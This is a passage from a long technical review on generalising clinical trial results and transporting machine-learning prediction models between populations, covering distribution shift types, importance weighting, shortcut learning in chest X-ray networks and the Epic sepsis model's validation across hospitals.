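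One of the six carried survival estimates for American cancer patients over to Canada, where the estimates could be checked against local survival records. Transporting survival estimates is harder than transporting a treatment effect, because the analyst has to account for everything that influences survival, not only effect modifiers.

Manufacturers do not seem to have used the methods either. *R WE ready for reimbursement?* summarises a 2025 review by Gupta and colleagues of appraisals by Canada's Drug Agency and by NICE, the equivalent body in England, from 2015 to 2024. The review covered cases in which assessors had criticised the use of foreign routine-care data, and the manufacturer had not applied a formal transport method in any of them.

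Teclistamab, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was one of these cases. Its manufacturer compared patients from a trial with no control group with American patients. The Canadian assessors objected that the American patients had received treatments not standard in Canada, that data from 2018 to 2021 were out of date by 2024, and that the two countries' patients might differ in unmeasured ways.

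*R WE ready for reimbursement?* calls the lack of a transport analysis a missed opportunity. Weighting could have adjusted for measured differences between the patients, but it could not have changed which treatments the Americans received. The review selected appraisals in which assessors had complained, so it can't show whether a formal analysis would have persuaded them.

### How much measured characteristics explain

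Experiments repeated at many sites allow far more checks than HALT-C does. If measured characteristics explain why the effect differs between sites, weighting the participants at every site to match the same population should make the effects converge.

*Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) weighted the sites in three American experiments on welfare-to-work programmes to a common population. The experiments covered 69,399 people at 59 sites, and the outcome was whether a person had a job two years later. Before weighting, the standard deviation of the true effects across sites was an estimated 6.0 percentage points. After weighting on 23 characteristics and some of their combinations, it was 5.7, so the characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation. The weights worked as intended, removing about 80% of the imbalance between the treated groups and the common population, but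 they also cut the median effective sample size per site from 729 to 181.

Most of the variation therefore came from something else, such as how each office ran its programme, or from unrecorded characteristics. Weighting still changed one conclusion. The Florida experiment had looked the least effective of the three, apparently in part because its participants were harder to help, but it no longer ranked last after weighting.

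Psychologists often attribute a failed replication to differences between the two samples. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested such explanations by weighting the replication's participants to resemble the original ones.

In one study, 82 Dutch students watched a film of a car crash and then thought about it, half of them while following a moving dot with their eyes. After reading a misleading account of the crash, the students who had moved their eyes answered an average of 1.14 fewer questions out of 15 correctly than the others. In a replication with 120 Californian students, the difference was only 0.09. The replicators pointed out that their students were more depressed. More than 13% had moderate or severe symptoms, compared with none of the Dutch students. Weighting on depression, age, sex and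 initial reactions to the film made little or no difference to the gap between the two studies' results. National culture is also an unlikely explanation, because another replication, this time in the Netherlands, also found little or no effect.

In the second case, Californian students who watched a comedy clip valued delayed payments about $3 more than those who watched a nature film, but among British students the comedy group valued them 6 cents less. The replicators thought the clip had failed to cheer up the British students, perhaps because the comedian had died since the original study. This is a difference in a mediator, like the marker in the New York example. Weighting the British students to match the Californians' reported moods did not narrow the gap.

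Neither case is a clean test of transport, because the original finding may have been a fluke, with no real effect to transport. Jin and colleagues correct for journals' tendency to publish significant results, but they assume that the original researchers didn't try several analyses and report the best one.

### Whether measured differences predict unmeasured ones

Projects that run the same experiments at many sites under a common plan largely avoid this problem. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two such projects, in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses, mostly from psychology. They used results from some sites to predict results at others. Even after they adjusted for covariates, their 95% prediction intervals contained the target site's estimate less than 95% of the time.

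*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) found similar problems in data from the Pipeline project, in which 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses. Estimators that adjust for covariates had large errors when carrying results between sites, and their intervals contained the right answer too rarely. Unmeasured differences may not be the only reason, since unstable weights also cause large errors. But the organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original findings to hold, so these sites were probably more alike than a trial and an ordinary clinic.

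If medical studies behave the same way, intervals like those for PopART and iPrEx are too narrow, because they allow for sampling error but not for unmeasured differences. *Beyond Reweighting* offers a way to decide how much to widen them. Across the 680 studies, the unmeasured shift was usually no larger than the measured one. This pattern appears only when each shift is standardised by how much that part of the outcome varies from person to person.

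Suppose that people's scores on a test vary with a standard deviation of 2 points because of measured characteristics and 10 points because of everything else. The different mix of people at a new site moves the expected result by 0.2 points, a tenth of the standard deviation from measured characteristics. The analyst would correct for the 0.2 points and then allow for a further error of up to 1 point, a tenth of the standard deviation from everything else. Measured characteristics can therefore be a good guide to how far apart two sites are even when adjusting for them removes little of the difference in results.

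Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain the pattern with a model in which many small chance differences between sites affect measured and unmeasured factors alike. This is plausible for laboratories that follow the same instructions, but much less so when the populations differ in one important respect, as those in RALES and Ontario may have differed in how often doctors tested patients' potassium. In that case, a small shift in the measured factors would be no reason to expect a small shift in the unmeasured ones.

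## Distribution shift described in the same terms

Moving a prediction model to a new hospital raises the same two problems as transporting a trial result. The mix of patients may differ in ways the records show, and patients with identical records may still have different outcomes at the two hospitals. Machine-learning researchers describe both as changes in a probability distribution.

### Three types of shift

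Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. As before, P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. There are two ways to split the probability of a particular combination of x and y:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

The first multiplies how common the inputs are by how often the outcome goes with them. The second multiplies how common the outcome is by how often it shows itself in those inputs. Each type of shift is a change in one of these factors:

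- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The new hospital has older patients, but the risk at each age is the same.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. More people have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) itself changes. Patients of the same age have a different risk.

Label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well, but an analyst can calculate that change from the new frequency of the outcome. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes in P(y | x) that this frequency does not explain.

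Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the distribution of X-rays must have changed, but that alone doesn't reveal the true rate of pneumonia or whether the model is still accurate. They point out that neither can be determined without some assumption about what the training distribution P and the new distribution Q have in common.

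Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on which variables were recorded. In the invented drug trial, younger people on the drug averaged 60 points and older people 42, and the share of older people rose from 20% in the trial to 70% in the target. For a model that predicts the score from age, this is covariate shift. If the records leave out age, people who look identical in the data average 56.4 points in the trial and 47.4 in the target. This is concept shift, even though the drug works as it did before. An unmeasured difference between trial and target therefore appears as concept shift in a model. *A Framework for Generalization and Transportation of Causal Estimates Under Covariate Shift* (Lal, Zheng and Ejdemyr, 2023) applies "covariate shift" to unobservable differences too. This hides an important distinction, because reweighting can correct only for observable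 differences.

### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that the direction of causation suggests which factor will stay the same. In causal prediction, the inputs cause the outcome. In anticausal prediction, the outcome causes the inputs. With a selection node, S, marking what differs between the two populations, the diagrams are

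```
causal:      S  →  inputs   →  outcome
anticausal:  S  →  outcome  →  inputs
```

In the causal diagram, holding the inputs fixed blocks the only path from S to the outcome, so P(y | x) carries over. This is covariate shift. In the anticausal diagram, S points directly to the outcome, so P(y | x) generally changes. But holding the outcome fixed blocks the path from S to the inputs, so P(x | y) carries over. This is label shift.

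Both diagrams assume that S points only to the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues justify this with a principle they call independence of mechanism and input. Under this principle, the process that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their causal example is predicting how a cell will splice a genetic sequence. The splicing machinery is probably much the same in different species, even though their genomes differ. Their anticausal example is reading handwritten digits, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. If a post office starts receiving more letters for a district whose code has many 7s, the 7s will look the same, but an ambiguous digit is more likely to be a 7.

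Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* that, in medicine, predicting a disease from its risk factors is causal, while diagnosing it from its symptoms is anticausal. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning is anticausal, including recognising objects in pictures and judging people's feelings from what they write. If so, covariate shift is an awkward assumption for many common machine learning tasks. But the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold when the inputs completely determine the outcome. For example, a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common cats are.

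Schölkopf and colleagues tested their principle indirectly. Extra inputs without outcomes should not help in learning P(y | x) if the inputs are causes, because P(x) then contains no information about it, but they may help if the inputs are effects. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published benchmark data sets into causal and anticausal ones and compared results with and without the extra inputs. In one set of numerical prediction tasks, the extra inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016) but usually brought little improvement in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

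This is modest support. There were few data sets, and Schölkopf and colleagues classified them by their own judgement. The test also used a single distribution at a time, so it could not show whether a mechanism stays the same from one hospital to the next. Many clinical models also use causes and effects together. A sepsis model may use a patient's age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and white blood cell count, which sepsis alters, so neither factor is clearly the stable one.

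### Importance weights are the trial correction

Let L(x, y) be a model's error on one case, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its average error in deployment is

Σ Q(x, y) × L(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × L(x, y).

The right-hand side is an average over the original distribution, with each case weighted by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight. The weight is defined only if every kind of case found in Q can also occur in P, which is the overlap condition again. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are equal and cancel, leaving Q(x)/P(x). An analyst can estimate this ratio from the inputs, without outcomes from the new hospital.

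Now pool the two data sets, with S = 1 for the original data and S = 0 for the target. By Bayes' rule,

Q(x) / P(x) = [Pr(S = 0 | x) / Pr(S = 1 | x)] × [Pr(S = 1) / Pr(S = 0)].

The first bracket is the inverse odds weight from trials. The second is the same for every case, so it drops out of a weighted average. In the invented trial, the importance weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for younger people and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for older people, which are the same as the inverse odds weights calculated earlier. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, recommend estimating the odds because this is much easier than estimating two high-dimensional distributions and dividing one by the other.

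The two fields now use each other's methods. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* describes a model whose developers merged two hospitals' records, used logistic regression to predict which hospital each patient came from, and weighted patients by the odds. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) is about trials but uses the machine-learning term "density ratio" for the weights.

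Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of patients in group A and 70% in group B. Its test set has 800 patients from A and 200 from B, so it is right about 760 + 140 = 900 of them, or 90%. At a new hospital, 30% of patients are from A and 70% from B. The weights are again 0.375 and 3.5, and the weighted accuracy is

(760 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 77.5%.

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic like group membership a prediction error modifier, by analogy with an effect modifier. Whether a characteristic is one depends on the model. Another classifier might be equally accurate in both groups, and then the change in the mix would not affect its overall accuracy.

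Now suppose that accuracy in group B also falls to 55% at the new hospital, perhaps because patients there come in at an earlier stage of disease. The true accuracy is then 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 55 = 67%. The weighted estimate is still 77.5%, because the calculation uses no outcomes from the new hospital.

Estimating a model's error can also require a stronger assumption than estimating an average outcome. To apply a trial's average outcome to another population, researchers need only assume that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcome in both populations. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that this assumption is not enough for measures such as mean squared error. Suppose a model predicts a score of 50 for a certain kind of patient. At the old hospital, half of these patients score 45 and half score 55, while at the new one, half score 40 and half score 60. The average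 is 50 in both places, but the mean squared error rises from 25 to 100.

### Correcting for label shift

Doctors know label shift as the effect of prevalence on a diagnostic test. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, the results are:

| Prevalence | People with the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Positives who have the disease |
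|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The positive predictive value, in the last column, falls by almost two thirds although the test itself has not changed. A model trained at 50% prevalence to give the probability of disease would report 90% for a patient with a positive result, when the correct probability is now 32%.

To correct for this, the analyst needs the new prevalence, which may not have been measured. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's output. If q is the new prevalence, the share of people who test positive is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). At the new hospital 14% test positive, so q = 0.05. The importance weights are then 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for people with the disease and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for everyone else.

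The method works with any number of outcomes and even an inaccurate model, provided the training data include every outcome and the model's outputs distinguish between them. For example, a test that was positive for half of the sick and half of the healthy would give 50% positives at any prevalence, so it could not reveal q. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

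Assuming the wrong type of shift can produce a large error. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep the old probabilities of disease, 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. With 14% testing positive, this implies a prevalence of 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 10% = 21%, four times the true figure. Both analyses fit the unlabelled data from the new hospital perfectly, but label shift is preferable because the disease causes the test result.

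Even that reason can fail, because a disease may look different in different places. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, a positive result was 17 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. Among people with higher blood pressure, it was only 3.8 times as common. If the new hospital has more patients with high blood pressure, P(x | y) changes too, and the calculation above gives the wrong prevalence.

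### The table of counterparts

The correspondence also holds within a single study. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) treats the patients who took a drug and those who didn't as two domains. To predict how the treated patients would have done without the drug, a model must learn from the untreated patients and then be applied to the treated ones. This task is mathematically equivalent to adapting a model under covariate shift.

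| Clinical research | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Study sample | Training data, and test data from the same source |
| Target population | Deployment distribution |
| Covariates | Inputs |
| Effect modifier | Prediction error modifier |
| Different mix of measured characteristics | Covariate shift |
| Different prevalence, same sensitivity and specificity | Label shift |
| Unmeasured effect modifier that differs between trial and target | Concept shift |
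| Conditional exchangeability | Same relation from input to outcome in both domains |
| Overlap (positivity) | Every input found in deployment can occur in training |
| Inverse odds weights | Importance weights |
| Outcome modelling | Applying the trained model to the target's inputs |

### Where the match breaks

A trial estimates a contrast between two treatments, while a model predicts the outcome. Anything that changes everyone's outcome by the same amount, such as the milder disease that added 5 points to every score in the invented trial, cancels out of the contrast but stays in the prediction. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* gives a simulated example in which six covariates affect the outcome, but an analyst needs only two of them to transport the risk difference. A model that lacks any of the six can make worse predictions if that covariate's distribution changes.

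Predictions are in one way easier to check than treatment effects. A hospital can wait to see which patients develop sepsis and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions, but no one can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

The contrast also lets a trial analyst ignore who normally gets the treatment, which a model's developer can't do. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model that learned from hospital records to predict death from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The original study was meant to help decide whom to admit, so the error could have been fatal.

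Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die on an ordinary ward and 5% die in intensive care. A hospital that sends 90% of them to intensive care will have a death rate of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5%. At a hospital that sends 20%, the rate will be 17%. Intensive care lowers the risk by 15 points in both places, so a trial's result would carry over unchanged, but a model trained at the first hospital would greatly underestimate the risk at the second. Adding intensive care as an input would make the prediction stable, but a model that helps to decide on admission has to run before anyone knows where the patient will go.

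A trial has a few named covariates, while a model's inputs may be pixels or words. Twenty yes-or-no covariates have about a million combinations, which is already too many for a trial to cover. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶. The weights also fail if a classifier can always identify which hospital an image came from, perhaps from a mark left by the scanner. The estimated odds that an original image is from the target are then zero, and so is every weight. Since the mark may have nothing to do with disease, an analyst could leave it out and weight on a short list of features, but would then have to assume, as in a trial, that the list includes everything relevant.

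For language models, the target distribution itself may be unclear. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that what people type depends on the model's earlier replies, the interface and the task, so a record of past conversations doesn't determine what future ones will look like. They argue that a benchmark average doesn't guarantee performance unless somebody can justify the assumptions that connect the test to its intended use. It may be possible to justify them for a narrow task, such as summarising one clinic's letters.

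The most important difference is how the relevant variables are chosen. In a trial, people choose the effect modifiers and argue about them using biology and earlier studies. Doll and Hill's readers, for example, could ask whether being a doctor changes what smoke does to the lungs. Fitting a model instead gives weight to any pattern that lowers the training error, including shortcut features whose link to the outcome may hold in only one hospital. The developer of a large network usually has no list of the patterns it uses, so a doctor can't question them in the same way.

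### Why weights often change little in large networks

Weights have a second use in machine learning because changing them during training can change the model, whereas changing them in a trial's analysis does not change the drug. Besides using weights to estimate a finished model's error in the target, developers can minimise the weighted error during training, hoping to get a model that suits the target better.

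Weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit the data. A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits best. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that under covariate shift, weighting has no such benefit if the model can represent the true relation, and unweighted fitting gives a more precise estimate. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study in which training sepsis models with such weights consistently improved their ranking of patients by risk, but did not always improve the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, particularly in the more complex models.

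A large network can often fit every training example, so it has no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images the network called dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image. Networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure has an advantage, because each of those models was a majority vote of nine networks.)

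When every image is labelled correctly, the ideal classifier is the same whatever the weights, which could explain why the weights had little effect. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. An ideal classifier should then always choose the favoured class once its weight is more than 19 times the other's, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. The networks fitted the flipped labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

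This happens because cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right. For simple linear classifiers, training on separable data provably leads, eventually, to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. If the nearest healthy patient has a test value of 2 and the nearest sick patient a value of 6, the boundary ends up at 4. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, giving the sick patient a weight of 10 is like adding nine copies of that patient, and the copies do not move the halfway point. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

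Weighting the loss does change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. In their simplified model of this effect, training ends with the same classifier with or without weights.

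Developers who stop training early will therefore see an effect from weighting the examples. Byrd and Lipton found that the language model BERT needed more than 100 passes through its data before its predictions settled, while developers usually stop after three or four. A penalty on large parameter values also preserves some of the effect. But the size of the correction then depends on when the developer stops or how large the penalty is, and neither depends on how the target differs from the training data. Discarding some of one class's examples, instead of giving them less weight, did change the networks' predictions, but left less data for training.

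Wang and colleagues instead changed the objective, using a loss that falls more slowly once an answer is right. This puts the boundary further from the heavily weighted examples. In their experiments, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% compared with weighted cross-entropy. However, in the case they analysed mathematically, the weights that worked were roughly the cubes of the standard ones. For example, if one class was ten times as common as the other in training but the two were equally common in the target, each example of the rarer class needed about 1,000 times the weight of an example of the other class, rather than the 10 times given by the ratio of Q to P.

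## How learned models come to depend on facts that do not carry over

A shortcut feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on one can still do well on held-out data from the same source, because the link holds there too. A hospital's patient mix or treatment decisions can create such a link. When a shortcut and a sounder rule both fit the training data, the model may learn the shortcut because it is easier to learn, or by chance. Many of the best-documented cases involve clinical prediction models.

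### Selection can make an irrelevant feature predictive

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, imagine a hospital that screens patients for meningitis. Some patients take beta blockers, which lower blood pressure and do not cause meningitis. But a local clinic looks after people with chronic heart disease, so people who take beta blockers and don't have meningitis rarely come to the hospital. With invented figures for 1,000 people with a fever, the records might look like this:

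| | With meningitis | Without, in the town | Without, at the hospital | Risk in the town | Risk in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On beta blockers | 20 | 180 | 30 | 10% | 40% |
| Not on beta blockers | 80 | 720 | 720 | 10% | 10% |

A model fitted to these records will treat beta blockers as a sign of meningitis. At a hospital with no such clinic nearby, it will wrongly predict meningitis in some people with heart disease. Inclusion in the records is a collider because meningitis and beta blockers both affect who comes to the hospital.

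The link can also arise without selection. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. If the records leave out smoking, the prescription serves as a partial proxy for it, and how good a proxy it is depends on local prescribing habits. Dropping beta blockers from the model doesn't fully solve the problem. Low blood pressure is a sign of meningitis, but beta blockers lower it too, so the predictions of a model that uses blood pressure still partly depend on prescribing habits.

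### The chest X-ray study

Pooling data from several hospitals can create shortcuts too. A 2018 study by Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and its pneumonia label also included X-rays on which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

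Zech and colleagues trained one network on Mount Sinai films, one on NIH films and one on both. Their AUROC scores were:

| Test films | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on NIH | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.862 | 0.773 | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

The pooled network scored 0.931 on the mixed films, but within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained there. It gained on the mixed films because telling the hospitals apart helps predict which of those films show pneumonia. Of the pneumonia films in the two collections, 91% came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the films without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film scored 0.861.

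Another network, trained to identify which hospital a film came from, was right about more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH films. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether pneumonia networks relied on such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on films from the two hospitals combined and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined films and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

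This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut and that this inflated their scores on films from the hospitals they were trained on. The evidence that it made them worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had so few pneumonia films that the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The network trained on all the films from both hospitals also scored highest at Indiana, though that could be chance as well.

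A model trained at a single hospital can still learn such shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used a different manufacturer's machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Later studies have found similar weaknesses. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that several network designs all did well on the public X-ray collection they were trained on and consistently poorly on others. The size of the drop depended more on which collections were used for training and testing than on the design. On the other collections, the networks typically still caught most disease but raised more false alarms.

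Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated each patient's chance of having the condition from clinical information available before the X-ray. When they matched or reweighted patients so that this estimate no longer predicted the diagnosis, the X-ray models did worse. Some of the models' apparent skill therefore depended on how prior risk was distributed among the patients.

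### Treatment decisions become part of the outcome

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk has often served as a warning about machine learning. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that people have misunderstood it. The researchers who built the model in 1997 had data on patients' chances of survival with usual hospital care. They wanted to know patients' chances if doctors sent them home, and openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients.

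That assumption failed for patients with asthma, who usually went straight to intensive care. A 2015 study used a type of model that people can read, so the researchers saw the asthma rule and corrected its weight by hand. Later writers said the model had missed vital context. Lasko and colleagues reply that it predicted what it was trained to predict, but its users wanted to know something else.

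They are right about the decision to send patients home, but the model can also fail at its original question. As in the earlier invented example, a model trained at a hospital that sends most asthma patients to intensive care will badly underestimate their risk at one that sends few, because usual care is different there. Correcting weights by hand works only when a doctor can see that a rule is wrong. Almost any doctor would notice the error about asthma, but might miss one about an obscure blood test.

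Treatment can also leave traces in a model's inputs. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that learns to detect the tube may do well at every hospital, since they all use tubes, but it could miss pneumothorax in a patient who does not have a tube yet. Good test results at several hospitals are therefore not enough to show that a model is useful.

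### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American health record software company, released a model that regularly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

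Treatment decisions probably explain part of the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help much.

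The comparison between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore mixes a change of hospital with a change in what counts as a correct prediction. The second change can matter a lot. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. With the same patients and the same model scores, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest is about half the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's, though it comes from a different model.

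Performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the first version of the model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. Wong and colleagues compared the first and second versions on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, using the same definition of sepsis throughout. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second between 0.82 and 0.92.

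The new version is clearly better, but each health system had first adjusted it using its own past records. The study therefore can't show how well the model would carry over without local data. Large differences remained even after the adjustment:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
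| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, which is simpler and was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. The model also depends on laboratory routines, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study therefore had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases but only 10% of Emory's.

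The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under two of their definitions when they used only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures. Under one of those definitions, however, using only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may have been using signs that doctors were already worried. But a separate measure of precision improved, so this restriction probably also changed the mix of patients.

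### Training favours features that are easy to learn

Selection and treatment explain how a shortcut gets into the data. A model can then use the shortcut even when a sounder feature is available, partly because of gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction reduces its error fastest.

Suppose that y is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. A model has two inputs, a scanner mark equal to 3y and a faint shadow on the lung equal to y. Both are perfectly reliable in the training data. The model's score is

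w₁ × mark + w₂ × shadow,

and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ is always three times w₂. The mark is also three times as large as the shadow, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. At a hospital where the mark appears at random, the model will follow the mark and be right only half the time, although the shadow alone would give the right answer for everyone.

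The shortcut can outweigh the sounder feature even when it is less reliable. If the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training cases, it still contributes 8.1 times as much as the shadow after the first step. Longer training can reverse this, because only the shadow matches the diagnosis in every case, but developers often stop early.

How easily a deep network learns a feature also depends on how complicated the feature is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, so the networks had learned to use the digits and ignore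 the vehicles.

Real shortcuts are rarely this perfect, but X-rays offer a similar contrast between a metal token, which looks much the same on every film, and pneumonia, which varies from patient to patient. Zech and colleagues point out that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which can remove subtle signs of disease and leave a network more dependent on other clues. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. More films from the same source will usually contain the same shortcut.

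### Many models fit equally well

Now suppose that the mark and the shadow are equally large, so both equal y. Any two positive weights that add up to 1 then give the same scores, both in training and on held-out patients from the same hospital, so no test there can distinguish models with different weights. At a hospital where the mark is random, a model with more weight on the shadow is always right, while one with more weight on the mark is right half the time.

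D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects details such as the starting weights. The photograph classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on deliberately degraded images. Similarly, networks that detected diabetic eye disease did about equally well on images from familiar types of camera but varied more on images from a type missing from the training data.

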